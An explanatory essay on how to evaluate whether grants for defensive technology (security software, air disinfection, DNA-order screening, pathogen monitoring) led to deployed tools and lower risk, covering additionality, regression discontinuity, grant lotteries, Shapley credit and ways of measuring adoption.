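# Evaluating whether defensive technology grants led to deployed tools and reduced risk

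## What are defensive technology grants meant to achieve, and what would count as success?

Governments, foundations and private donors give defensive technology grants to people who build or spread tools whose main use is to protect against large harms, chiefly cyberattacks and pandemics. Examples include software that repairs security flaws and equipment that disinfects indoor air. The funders want to make these harms less likely or less severe. A project can succeed at the early steps toward that goal and still fail at later ones. For example, a team may write excellent software that nobody installs. To judge a grant, an evaluator has to decide which step counts as success and then find evidence that the project reached it.

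### Defensive technology and d/acc

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) distinguished technologies that make it easier to attack others from technologies that make it easier to defend, and argued for speeding up the defensive ones. He named this position d/acc, in response to "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), a movement that favours faster technological progress in nearly all areas. The "d" could stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), combined all four meanings in a call to build technologies that shift the balance toward defence without giving central authorities more power. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had already called the underlying idea differential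 technology development.

Buterin's example from cybersecurity is the trusted chip in a phone, which runs a small, separate operating system that can stay safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the device. His example from pandemic defence is indoor air filtering, which slows an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. He also counts resilient physical infrastructure and "info-defence" as defensive. Info-defence covers tools against scams and misinformation, where people disagree about who the attacker is.

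Defensive technology has no sharp boundary, as Buterin concedes, and one technology may play different roles at different times. This is a practical problem for grant-makers, because attackers as well as defenders can use a program that finds flaws in software.

d/acc is also narrower than defensive technology. A system of mass surveillance might prevent some attacks and would still fail Buterin's test, because it concentrates power. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu coins (a cryptocurrency) in 2021, requires every project it supports to be open source, meaning that anyone may inspect and copy the work. A d/acc donor can therefore regard an open vaccine design as a partial success even if a closed one would have protected as many people. Other donors may not care about openness at all. Both still need to know whether the harm became less likely.

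### Who pays, and on what terms

Many funders pay for such work without using Buterin's term. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. DARPA has since joined the National Science Foundation (NSF) in AI Forge, a programme that NSF says aims to make AI more reliable in high-stakes settings and secure in contested ones. The Common Good Cyber Fund gets its money from the Internet Society, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and five governments (the British, Dutch, German, Canadian and Australian). Its latest round gives 14 nonprofits a total of $3.85 million over two years, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees* (2026).

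Some foundations work on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expected to direct more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026. The foundation Good Ventures lists a February 2025 grant of $3.43 million to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio to detect new pathogens early. It lists another from that month for a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light for disinfecting the air in occupied rooms. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, though that programme also covers the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Among crypto donors, Balvi has paid for far-UVC research, air filtering and cheap molecular tests. The news site ForkLog reported in 2026 that Buterin had committed about $43 million to open,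 secure software and hardware.

These totals are hard to compare, partly because some of the support is not money that recipients can spend on whatever they need most. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers computing power and office space as well as cash. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program* described a $1 million programme for defensive uses of AI, given out in portions of $10,000 as cash or credits for OpenAI's own models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that the company's later commitment offered AI tools, training and technical aid, with priority for operators of essential US services.

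The terms of payment matter more for evaluation than the amounts. Under a contract, the funder orders a specified product and can withhold payment if the supplier does not deliver it. An investor gets a share of a company or a claim to repayment, so profits and losses eventually show how the investment went. A prize sponsor announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it, and the judging leaves a record of how well each entry performed. A grant-maker typically pays in advance for work toward an agreed purpose and gets a report at the end. That arrangement suits research whose product nobody can specify beforehand, but it leaves little evidence unless someone sets out to collect it.

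### Why sales figures are missing

For an ordinary product, sales supply some of that evidence. A customer who pays $50 a year for a password manager presumably thinks it worth at least $50, and a renewal suggests that the customer still uses it. Many defensive technologies have no such record because they are public goods, which many people can benefit from without paying and without using them up. Anyone can copy open-source security software, for example, without leaving less for others, and people who have never heard of it benefit when their bank runs it. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that safety and security are often undersupplied public goods. Each beneficiary can wait for somebody else to pay, which is the usual argument for a grant. The tools that most need grants therefore tend to have no revenue as evidence of their value.

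It is also hard to replace the missing prices by asking people what a project is worth. In a well-known study that Buterin describes in a 2025 essay, people said they would pay roughly $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Buterin has worked on several mechanisms for funding public goods and acknowledges their faults. Quadratic funding, which divides a matching pool so that many small donations count for more than one large one, tends to become a popularity contest, and obscure components on which other software depends may get nothing. Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful, but in the version Buterin describes, a small group of experts decides what was useful, and personal ties affect their choices. Under a newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how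 much. These comparisons may well rank projects more sensibly, but they are still opinions about value and don't measure how many attacks a project prevented.

Some defensive tools do sell, such as security services for companies and air purifiers for households. Buterin notes that several of Balvi's grantees have built successful businesses on open-source work. Zaremba observes that large firms can spend heavily on their own defences, so the OpenAI Foundation plans to concentrate on organizations with fewer resources. A grant probably makes less difference when customers are already willing to pay for a tool.

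### From grant to lower risk

Evaluators call the sequence from a payment to its intended result a results chain. For defensive technology, the chain runs from the grant to an output, adoption, a protective effect, and finally lower risk.

Suppose a foundation pays a team to write a free program that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software. The output is what the team produces directly, such as the code, a prototype, or a paper about the method. Adoption begins when people other than the program's makers use it routinely, so a month's trial at two friendly hospitals would not qualify. Once the program is in routine use, the evaluator can assess coverage, the share of exposed people or systems that it protects. In this example, coverage is the share of at-risk hospitals that the program protects.

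The protective effect depends on efficacy, the share of harm that a tool prevents when people use it properly. Efficacy can be much lower than technical performance suggests. A program that repairs nine flaws out of ten might prevent far less than nine tenths of the harm, since an intruder may need only the tenth flaw or may get in with a stolen password. Lower risk, the last link, means fewer or less damaging attacks across all hospitals, including those that never installed a tool.

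Public accounts of grants mostly describe the start of this chain. The Internet Society Foundation's announcement of a $300,000 grant to ARTICLE 19, a human rights organization, lists an expanded help desk, security assessments and training for local practitioners, which is reasonable for work that has barely begun. A later evaluation would have to establish how many journalists and activists rely on the help desk, and whether spyware reaches fewer of their phones. Studies can also stop partway along the chain. The Atlantic Council's *O$$ security* (2024) looked for a correlation between the funding of open-source projects and their security practices. Good practices are closer to protection than a published budget, but a well-run project can still release a flaw that attackers exploit.

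Use is harder to measure for pandemic tools, because many of them matter only in an emergency. Respirators in a warehouse, for example, have no routine users. The useful measure for such equipment is the share of people it would protect when an outbreak arrived, which depends on the size of the stockpile and whether anyone could distribute it in time.

### A simple product

A short formula links these quantities:

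**share of baseline risk removed by the grant = additionality × coverage × efficacy**

Baseline risk is the chance or expected size of the harm if the tool did not exist. Additionality is the share of an observed result that would not have occurred without the grant. It depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the funding.

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 equally exposed hospitals, 30 use the program, so coverage is 0.3. Without the grant, another donor would have paid for a slower version of the project, and 18 hospitals would be using the program today. The grant accounts for the other 12, so additionality is 12/30, or 0.4. In a hospital that uses it properly, the program prevents half of the harm from attacks, so efficacy is 0.5. Multiplying the three gives a risk reduction of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6% of the baseline risk.

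If the 100 hospitals would lose $100 million a year with no such program, they would lose $91 million without the grant and $85 million with it. The foundation can therefore take credit for reducing losses by $6 million a year. An evaluator who ignored what would have happened without the grant would credit the foundation with $15 million.

Because the factors multiply, a grant removes no risk if any one of them is zero. That happens if no hospital installs the program, if all 30 hospitals would have had it anyway, or if the program stops no attacks. In the last case, the program may also create false confidence. A zero does not prove that the funder chose badly, though. Good Ventures is open to high-risk, high-reward projects as well as safe bets, and a funder of that kind may expect most grants to achieve nothing and a few to do enough good to justify the rest, so its success should be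 judged across all its grants.

Errors in these factors also multiply. Suppose the true value of each factor could be anywhere from half to double the evaluator's estimate. Additionality then lies between 0.2 and 0.8, coverage between 0.15 and 0.6, and efficacy between 0.25 and 1, so the product could be anything from 0.75% to 48%. An overall estimate is of little use until its parts are known more precisely, and each part needs a different kind of evidence. Each of the following questions concerns one link: what would have happened without the grant, whether anyone uses the tool, whether it prevents harm where people use it, and whether the risk itself has fallen.

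### Where the product misleads

Multiplying the factors works only if they are independent, and often they are not. The hospitals that install a new security program are likely to be those with capable technical staff, which were already safer. If the 30 adopters account for only a tenth of the expected losses, coverage weighted by risk is 0.1 rather than 0.3, and the grant has removed 2% of the baseline risk instead of 6%. Widening coverage can also lower efficacy, as when a tool spreads to users who have no time to set it up correctly.

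With infectious disease, by contrast, two partial measures can work together even if neither would be enough alone. In a 2025 essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because widespread air filtering has already cut transmission, and because 60% of people wear a mask when an air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect 2.4 others. If cleaner air cuts that by 40%, the figure falls to 1.44 and the epidemic keeps growing. Masks and isolation, if they also cut transmission by 40%, would have the same result on their own. Together, the two measures reduce the figure to about 0.86, and the outbreak shrinks. An evaluator who studied either tool in isolation would miss most of its value, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between the two grants.

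Unlike viruses, attackers can also plan around a defence. A criminal gang that finds 30 hospitals well protected may attack the other 70 instead, which shifts the losses but hardly changes the total. But if enough hospitals become hard targets, the gang may give up on hospitals altogether, which also benefits those without the program. The formula does not account for either response, or for attackers who adopt the tool themselves. Criminals can also use a free program that finds flaws, and if they use it more effectively than the hospitals do, the grant has increased the risk.

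## How can anyone tell what would have happened without the grant?

In the hospital example, the foundation could take credit for 12 of the 30 hospitals because the other 18 would have had the program anyway. Nobody can observe the figure of 18, because the foundation did make the grant. An evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, either from the accounts of people who were involved or from similar projects that got no money. Similar projects provide much better evidence, but this method requires a lot of applicants.

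### Asking the people who got the money

The cheapest method is to ask grantees, as the founders of Fast Grants did. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started this emergency fund for Covid-19 research in April 2020, promising decisions within 48 hours. It raised over $50 million that year and made more than 260 grants. The founders later asked recipients how much the grant had accelerated their work. In *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), an essay published by the venture capital firm a16z, they reported that 32% of respondents said "a few months" and 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant.

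The founders heavily discounted the second figure, in which recipients credited the fund with whole projects. They thought it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually, and their best guess was that the fund had made some important work happen perhaps six months sooner.

Recipients have reasons to overstate how much a grant mattered, since they are grateful and may want to apply again. Even a scrupulous recipient can't really know what would have happened without it. For example, a virologist who had heard nothing from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in April 2020 did not know whether the agency would have funded the work in July, or whether another laboratory was about to run the same experiment.

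The survey also went only to winners. Fast Grants rejected well over 5,000 of the more than 6,000 applications it received, and surveying those applicants could have shown how many did the work without the grant. Their proposals were probably weaker on average, which limits the comparison, but the applicants had no reason to flatter the fund.

A funder can get better answers by asking narrower questions earlier, such as what other applications the team has pending and what it will do if refused. Applicants may still exaggerate their need, but the evaluator can later check whether all the other applications they listed existed and what became of them.

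### Tracing how it happened

Contribution analysis takes this checking further. John Mayne recommended it in *Contribution analysis* (2008) for programmes where an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator writes down the steps by which the grant is supposed to have led to the result, and lists the other things that could have produced it. The evaluator then gathers evidence for each, writes a provisional account, looks for its weak points, and usually gathers more evidence. By the standard of proof that Befani and Mayne proposed, it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference if the steps happened and the evaluator has accounted for the other major influences (quoted in *Contribution analysis briefing* by TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education).

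The most useful evidence is evidence that would be unlikely if a rival explanation were true. One of the best-known Fast Grants went to SalivaDirect, a team at Yale which showed that saliva tests for Covid-19 can work as well as nasal swabs. According to the founders of Fast Grants, the team had already failed to get timely money from Yale's School of Public Health. This is evidence against the explanation that Yale, with an endowment of more than $30 billion, would have paid for the work itself. Berkeley scientists also received Fast Grants, and the university's press office wrote in May 2020 that NIH had not approved any of the many proposals Berkeley had sent it since the pandemic began. That statement is stronger evidence than a survey answer given a year later, because the press office was complaining about NIH and had no need to please Fast Grants.

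Neither fact rules out the possibility that another university would have validated a saliva test at about the same time. To test this, an evaluator would have to find out what other laboratories were doing in spring 2020.

Even when done well, contribution analysis supports only a yes-or-no conclusion about whether a grant contributed to an outcome, whereas additionality is the share of the outcome that would not have happened without the grant. The Fast Grants founders write that their money helped enable a roughly sixfold increase in US surveillance sequencing, the reading of virus samples to track new variants, around the start of 2021. That may well be true, but it would be true whether the fund accounted for most of the increase or a twentieth of it. The evaluation theorist Michael Patton, quoted in MandE NEWS's *Making causal claims*, has a related worry that contribution is such a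 weak criterion that an evaluator is extremely unlikely ever to find none. One safeguard is to write down in advance which findings would count against the grant.

### Applicants just above and just below the line

To estimate additionality, evaluators need to know what happened to comparable people who didn't get the grant. Rejected applicants are the natural comparison group, but simply comparing their results with the winners' is misleading. If the reviewers had any skill at picking projects, the winners started with better ones and would have done better even without the grant.

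Regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem by concentrating on applicants near the funding cutoff. Suppose reviewers score 200 proposals on a 100-point scale and the budget covers the top 60, so the cutoff is 71 points. Proposals with 70 and 71 points are nearly the same, unlike those with 30 and 95, and only the size of the budget separates them. The evaluator follows up both funded and unfunded projects and fits one trend of success against score below the cutoff and another above it. Success will probably rise with the score on both sides. If it also jumps at 71, the grant is the likely cause, because nothing else changes there. If 20% of projects just below the cutoff led to a tool in routine use, against 30% just above, the grant added 10 percentage points, and additionality for those winners is 10/30, or one third.

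*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), a study of US Air Force awards, sets out strict conditions for using the method. Reviewers must finish scoring before anyone makes an award, winning must depend only on whether the score is above the line, and nobody must be able to push a favourite over it. The analysis must also account for how success varies with the score. An evaluator can partly test for favouritism. Suspiciously many proposals just above the line would be a sign of it, as would winners who were already bigger or better funded than the near-misses before the award.

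The economist Sabrina Howell had earlier applied the method to grants that the US Department of Energy made under the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which federal agencies pay small firms to develop new technology. Officials ranked about ten applicants in a typical competition without knowing how many would win, and an average of 1.7 did. A winner got up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) reported that such an award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The working version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), used records of 7,436 firms, with rankings from 1995 onward, and reported that this chance rose from 10% to 19%. It also reported that the chance of earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%.

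These figures convert directly into additionality. About 9 of every 19 winners that raised venture capital (47%) would not have done so without the award. The award accounts for 11 of every 63 winners that earned revenue (17%). The same grants therefore have very different additionality for different results, and a single figure doesn't mean much unless the evaluator says which result it refers to.

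Howell's evidence suggests that grants helped firms by paying for early testing, rather than by impressing investors with the government's choice. Santoleri and colleagues, in *The effects of R&D grants*, found the same in a European programme, where firms that received a mark of quality but no funds did no better afterwards.

For defensive technology, the more serious gap is in evidence about later results, such as deployment. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) studied over 4,500 firms and found that the first award raised employment by about 19%, revenue by 15%, and patents (weighted by how often later patents cited them) by around 250%. But Howell had no data on whether anyone deployed the technology, and could not link a firm's patents or staff to the project the grant funded. The larger second-stage awards, of up to $1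 million, had too few applicants per competition for regression discontinuity. A simpler comparison, which if anything would overstate their benefits, found no significant effect on jobs, revenue or wages. This may be partly because of who applied: in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell notes that almost 40% of first-stage winners never sought the second award, and that firms with venture capital were especially likely not to apply.

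The Air Force study measures an outcome closer to adoption. The Air Force had traditionally specified in detail what it wanted, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the service might need. Howell and colleagues followed 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. They counted a later defence contract outside SBIR as adoption, because the military can't use the technology without one.

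| Later result | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital | +12 percentage points |
| At least one patent | +8.9 percentage points |

Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though the award was about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. The estimated effect on defence contracts was a drop of 8.6 points, though chance could explain it. Howell and colleagues also advise caution about the exact size of the 11.4-point gain, because its range of uncertainty is wide.

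A contract is also not quite the same as use, and it may not be for the technology that the award supported, since the records link awards to contracts only through the firm. Aevum, an open winner that designs rockets that launch from drones, received its $50,000 award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. Two months is very little time for a small study to bring about a launch contract, so someone who looked only at this case might give the award too much credit. Comparing winners with near-misses guards against that, because some near-misses were also about to win contracts.

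An estimate of one grant program's effect may not apply to another. Open and conventional awards came from the same service and went through the same review process, yet the open awards had a clear effect and the conventional ones had none. A foundation that funds air disinfection therefore can't assume that its additionality is 47% because the Energy Department's was.

Not every funder can produce its own figure this way, because the method needs many applicants, a real cut-off and complete records of rejected applicants. Records are sometimes lost, as when the Air Force inadvertently destroyed several years of its evaluation data in 2016. A foundation whose staff seek out grantees one at a time has no cut-off to study. Where a cut-off exists, the result applies most directly to the projects near it. That is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to add or cut ten grants, but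 it may be of little use for judging the effect of a grant to a top project that everybody wanted to fund.

### Drawing lots

Howell's 2014 paper found that the rank reviewers gave a firm in its competition did not predict how well it did later, once the effect of the award itwas removed. If experts can't tell which of several good proposals will succeed, a funder loses little by choosing among them by lottery, and gains the cleanest comparison available. Because only chance then separates winners from losers, any lasting difference between two large enough groups is due to the grant.

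Several funders now award some grants by lottery, although usually to save effort or reduce bias rather than to measure the grants' effects. Reviewers first reject proposals below a quality threshold, and the funder picks at random from the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the users. It also notes the main objection, that such a lottery can fund a weak proposal and turn down one that is clearly better. A funder can reduce that risk by funding the outstanding proposals outright and drawing lots only among those it can't rank.

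In 2013, New Zealand's council began its lottery, which has produced one of the few direct tests of research grants. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers and received citations at 1.06 times the rate, so there was no clear effect. The lottery removes bias from the comparison, but with so few people, the result for publications was compatible with anything from a third fewer to 39% more.

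The Dutch government ran a larger experiment in 2004 and 2005, using a lottery to give small firms €7,500 vouchers for research at universities and other public institutes. According to Innovation Growth Lab's database of such trials, 90% of the winners commissioned a project, compared with 10% of the losers. Additionality for the projects is therefore (90 − 10)/90, or 89%. Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg (2006) report that of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project that would not have happened otherwise, one paid for a project that would have happened anyway, and one went unused.

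That figure is impressive for the first link in the chain, but the later links are less clear. Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007) found some evidence of better production processes but none of new or better products, and the winners did not go back to public institutes more often over the next year and a half. Even these findings are shaky, because half of the firms with 2004 vouchers had not answered the survey. In *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers*, Roelandt and van der Wiel (2020) avoided the problem of missing answers by using official statistics. They reported that twelve years after the lottery, the winners had a 4% higher survival rate, 12% more hours of research and development, and 12% more employment, with no significant gain in productivity. Both authors worked for the Dutch economics ministry, but a lottery and official records leave less room for wishful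 thinking than a survey.

Much more evidence should come from the British Academy, which has drawn lots for its small humanities and social science grants since 2022. The trial will now run to 2028, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Results so far cover who applies and who wins, because the research takes up to two years and its effects take longer. In the 2025-26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If about 60% passed the quality threshold, as in earlier rounds, nearly 500 good applications lost only by chance and would make an excellent comparison group.

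None of these funders designed its lottery with defensive technology in mind. Public goods would also complicate a comparison of winners and losers in a way that vouchers for private firms do not, because if a winning team releases a free security program, the losing teams and their users can install it too. The comparison would show whether the grant produced software, but not how much safer the software made everybody.

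### Eighteen months early

Often the honest answer to the counterfactual question is "the same thing, but later". The grant then earns credit for the time it saved.

Suppose the hospital program prevents $15 million of losses a year, and the hospitals will replace the software it protects in ten years, whoever builds the program. With the grant, the program prevents $150 million of losses. Without it, another donor would have paid for the same program 18 months later, and it would have prevented 8.5 × $15 million, or $127.5 million. The grant is therefore responsible for preventing $22.5 million of losses, which is 15% of the $150 million.

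The grant is still worth $22.5 million if hospitals take three years to install the program. Without the grant, the program would arrive 18 months later and go through the same slow start. It would therefore lose 18 months of full use before the hospitals replace their software, rather than the first 18 months, when hardly anyone uses it.

The result depends on the date of the evaluation. An evaluator who does the calculation today finds the 40% additionality of the original example. A few years later, the slower version would have caught up, and the same calculation would give zero. Neither figure measures additionality over the program's whole life, so the evaluator needs to compare the two curves from beginning to end.

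The value of developing a pandemic tool sooner depends on when the head start comes. Six months' progress on a Covid-19 test was valuable in 2020 because thousands of people were dying every day. For a tool meant for a future pandemic, suppose the chance of one starting is 2% a year. An 18-month head start then has about a 3% chance of covering the start of a pandemic. In the other 97% of cases, the head start prevents nothing if the tool would have been ready in time anyway.

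### Where the other money goes

Even if a second donor would have paid instead, the first donor's grant achieved something if the second donor puts the money it saves to good use.

Suppose foundation A pays $1 million for a project that prevents $6 million of losses. Foundation B would otherwise have paid for it, and now spends its $1 million on its next choice, which prevents $2 million of losses. The real effect of A's grant is then $2 million. If there was only a 60% chance that B would have funded the project, the expected effect is 0.4 × $6 million + 0.6 × $2 million, or $3.6 million. If B would certainly have funded it and now never spends the money, the effect is zero. To estimate the effect, A has to know something about B's plans, and the simplest way to find out is to ask B before making the grant.

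Howell's research found that the Energy Department's first-stage awards did not, on average, displace private money. But NBER's summary of the Energy Department and Air Force research reports that awards do seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. This makes sense because an established firm could often have paid for the work itself, while a small new firm has few other sources of funding. A funder who wants high additionality should probably look for small new firms and accept that more of the projects will fail.

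If a grant helps a security firm raise $5 million, the investors might otherwise have put that money into a different security firm, so total investment in security may not have risen by the full amount. Howell cautions that the results for energy firms do not show how the programme affected energy investment as a whole.

A funded project can also displace a similar unfunded one. If two teams propose almost the same flaw-finding tool, the winner may build it and the runner-up may give up because someone else is already building it. Comparing the two would credit the grant with a new tool, although the runner-up might have built it if the winner hadn't. Howell looked for harm to losing applicants in the Energy Department's programme and found none, but it would be unwise to assume the same in a small field with one obvious next tool to build.

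### Two funders, one result

Even when it is clear what would have happened without each grant, funders can count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a project needs $2 million and prevents $10 million of losses. Foundations A and B each give $1 million, and the project would fail if either withheld its grant. Each foundation can truthfully claim that its grant prevented $10 million of losses, so together they claim $20 million, twice what the project prevented.

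The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit among funders so that their shares add up to the total. Each funder's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Whichever of A and B joins first adds nothing and the other adds $10 million, so each gets $5 million of the credit.

If $1 million were enough and both foundations paid anyway, whoever arrived first would add $10 million of value and the other would add nothing, so each foundation's Shapley value would again be $5 million. But if either one had not paid, the project would still have gone ahead.

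| | Both grants needed | Either grant enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lost if A alone withdraws | $10 million | $0 |
| Lost if B alone withdraws | $10 million | $0 |
| The two claims added together | $20 million | $0 |
| Shapley value for each | $5 million | $5 million |

The main argument for Shapley values is that they lead to better choices when several funders plan at once. Suppose that A and B could each spend their $1 million alone on something that prevents $6 million of losses. If each expects the other to join the shared project and credits itself with the full $10 million, both will join, and they will prevent $10 million of losses instead of the $12 million they could have prevented separately. If each credited itself with its Shapley value of $5 million, both would see that the $6 million option was better. Shapley values also prevent double counting in published results. Ten funders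 who were all necessary to one success could otherwise each report it in full, and a donor who added up their annual reports would count it ten times.

The argument against Shapley values is that they can lead a donor to the wrong next decision. Take the same two foundations, but suppose B has already spent its $1 million on the shared project and can't get it back. If A joins, the total is $10 million. If A goes its own way, the total is $6 million and B's money is wasted. A should join, but if it compared its Shapley credit of $5 million with the $6 million, it would go elsewhere. The table shows the opposite mistake. When either grant is enough, the second donor adds nothing, but a credit of $5 million might persuade it to stay.

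The calculation is also hard to do in practice, because it needs a value for every combination of contributors, including combinations that never existed. Two funders require three values, but ten require 1,023. The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. The programmers were necessary too, and if the evaluator counts them as a third party, each foundation's share drops from a half to a third even though nothing else has changed.

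It is sensible to use Shapley values to report past results and counterfactuals to choose the next grant, and I think most evaluators could accept this. Funders who can talk to each other have a better option than either, which is to compare the total effects of whole plans. In Buterin's imagined pandemic, cleaner air and masks together stop an outbreak that neither could stop alone. How the two funders share the credit hardly matters, as long as neither pulls out because its own half looks too small.

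### A programme of 20 unlike grants

Many funders of defensive technology have far fewer than 2,283 applicants. A typical programme might make 20 grants, including a few for security software, one for a study of ultraviolet lamps and one for a stockpile of respirators. Statistical comparison is nearly hopeless with so few projects. Suppose such a programme drew lots among 40 good proposals, and 8 of the 20 funded projects led to a tool in routine use, compared with 4 of the 20 unfunded ones. The 95% confidence interval for that 20-point difference would run from about −8 to +48 points, so the grants may have had no effect even though the success rate was twice as high with funding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the funder would need about 80 projects in each group. It would also have to count a working lamp and a working program as the same kind of success.

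Such a programme has to work case by case. Before each decision, its staff can write down what the applicant expects to do if refused, which other funders are interested, and how soon a rival might build the same thing. They can also keep a list of the 20 or so rejected proposals that came closest to winning. Two years later, someone who doesn't depend on the funder for money can follow up the grantees and these near-misses, check the dated predictions, and look for evidence of whether the grant or something else led to the results. The near-misses are too few for statistics, but if 12 of them found money elsewhere within six months, the funder should doubt any grantee who says the work would never have happened without the grant.

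Evaluators should give the result for each grant as a range, such as "between 12 and 24 months sooner" or "a 30% to 70% chance that nobody else would have paid". Anyone reviewing the whole portfolio can then check whether the conclusion still holds at the low end of those ranges.

Lotteries still make sense for any part of a programme that consists of many small, similar awards. OpenAI's first cybersecurity grants are an example, with $1 million offered in portions of $10,000, enough for 100 awards. If such a funder has more good applicants than money, drawing lots among them costs almost nothing, provided that it also keeps in touch with those who lose.

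## How do evaluators find out whether a funded tool is in use?

In the hospital example, evaluators knew that 30 of the 100 hospitals used the program. In reality, even the team that wrote it might never hear of most of the hospitals running it. The team would know only when it released the code and perhaps how often people had downloaded it. Evaluators usually have to infer use from indirect records, and they can easily mistake evidence that a tool is available for evidence that people rely on it.

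### Six stages of adoption

A tool has to get through about six stages between its release and lasting protection.

| Stage | What it would mean for the hospital program |
|---|---|
| Published | Anyone can read and copy the code |
| Installable | A technician who has never met the team can get it running |
| Tried | A hospital runs it on a few test machines |
| In routine use | It runs every week and a member of staff deals with the results |
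| Wide coverage | The hospitals using it have a meaningful share of the machines at risk |
| Lasting | They still use it a year after the grant ends |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the systems from that contest as available open source, which is the first stage. Research software often fails at the second, installation by outsiders, because it needs the makers' own servers or undocumented settings. This stage is the cheapest to check, because a funder can pay a technician for a day to install the tool from the published instructions.

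Trials are easy to mistake for adoption. A hospital may agree to one because the team offers to do all the work, and the tool may stop running when the team leaves. To tell routine use from a long trial, an evaluator can ask who responds to the tool's warnings and what happened the last time it broke, because a hospital that relied on the tool would have noticed.

A "meaningful share" has no standard threshold, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the data. The last stage depends mostly on who will pay for upkeep, since software needs updates and lamps wear out.

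### Counting software

Downloads are easy to count, but they are the least direct evidence of use. Many software companies run automatic tests that download a new copy of every component each time, so one server running 200 tests a day adds 73,000 downloads a year. A hospital group, on the other hand, might download the program once and copy it to 4,000 machines. The download count can therefore be far higher or far lower than actual use, and the evaluator may not know which.

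A better sign is the number of other projects that include the tool as a component, because a developer had to choose it for each one. This count misses private code, such as the software inside many medical devices, and it includes projects their developers have since abandoned.

For a tool that repairs flaws, an evaluator can count how many of its patches the software's maintainers accept. Acceptance means someone outside the team judged the repair good enough to use. But a team can raise its acceptance rate by submitting only easy patches, and some patches may fix flaws that no attacker could have reached.

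The measure closest to protection is the number of machines running the patched version. Hardly anyone can count these across a whole industry, but security companies can count them among their own customers. Palo Alto Networks, for example, used data from customers of its monitoring service to check more than 200,000 hospital infusion pumps for known flaws. Hospitals that pay for monitoring probably maintain their equipment better than those that don't, so the results may make hospitals in general look safer than they are. Even a patched machine may be at risk if its owner has turned off the feature that protects it.

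### Counting devices

A manufacturer of air-disinfecting lamps knows how many it has shipped, but some may still be in their boxes or, like many air purifiers, switched off. A meter that records running time can show whether a lamp is being used, but more hours don't always mean more protection. A classroom lamp on a timer for 30 hours of lessons a week protects pupils during those lessons just as well as one left on for all 168 hours.

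Floor area has a similar fault. One lamp system might cover a 500-square-metre warehouse with 5 workers, while another covers a 60-square-metre classroom with 30 people. By area, the warehouse counts about eight times as much as the classroom, even though the classroom holds six times as many people. The rated area is also usually the manufacturer's own figure and may assume a lower ceiling than the room has.

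A more useful measure is the share of people's time at risk that they spend in treated air. If a school has lamps in every classroom, and pupils spend 25 hours a week in classrooms and 10 in the canteen, the corridors and the school bus, the lamps cover 71% of those hours, even though a count of classrooms would show 100% coverage. Measuring this takes a timetable and some observation as well as a meter, so a funder may have to settle for a sample of schools.

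### Counting monitoring and screening

Some grants pay for monitoring. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. The obvious measure of use is the share of all orders that are screened, though suppliers that don't screen may not publish their sales. If the share is 80%, screening covers 80% of customers who order something dangerous by mistake or without thinking. But somebody who wants to avoid screening will look for a supplier that doesn't do it, so coverage of deliberate misuse could be close to zero.

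The share of the population that a disease monitoring service covers can understate how many people benefit. A laboratory that tests sewage from 2% of a country's people may give everyone an early warning if a new virus reaches those people soon enough. But a sewage plant serving a million people adds a million to the coverage figure even if the laboratory takes one sample a month and needs three weeks to report the result. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the service takes samples and how quickly it reports results, as well as how many people it covers.

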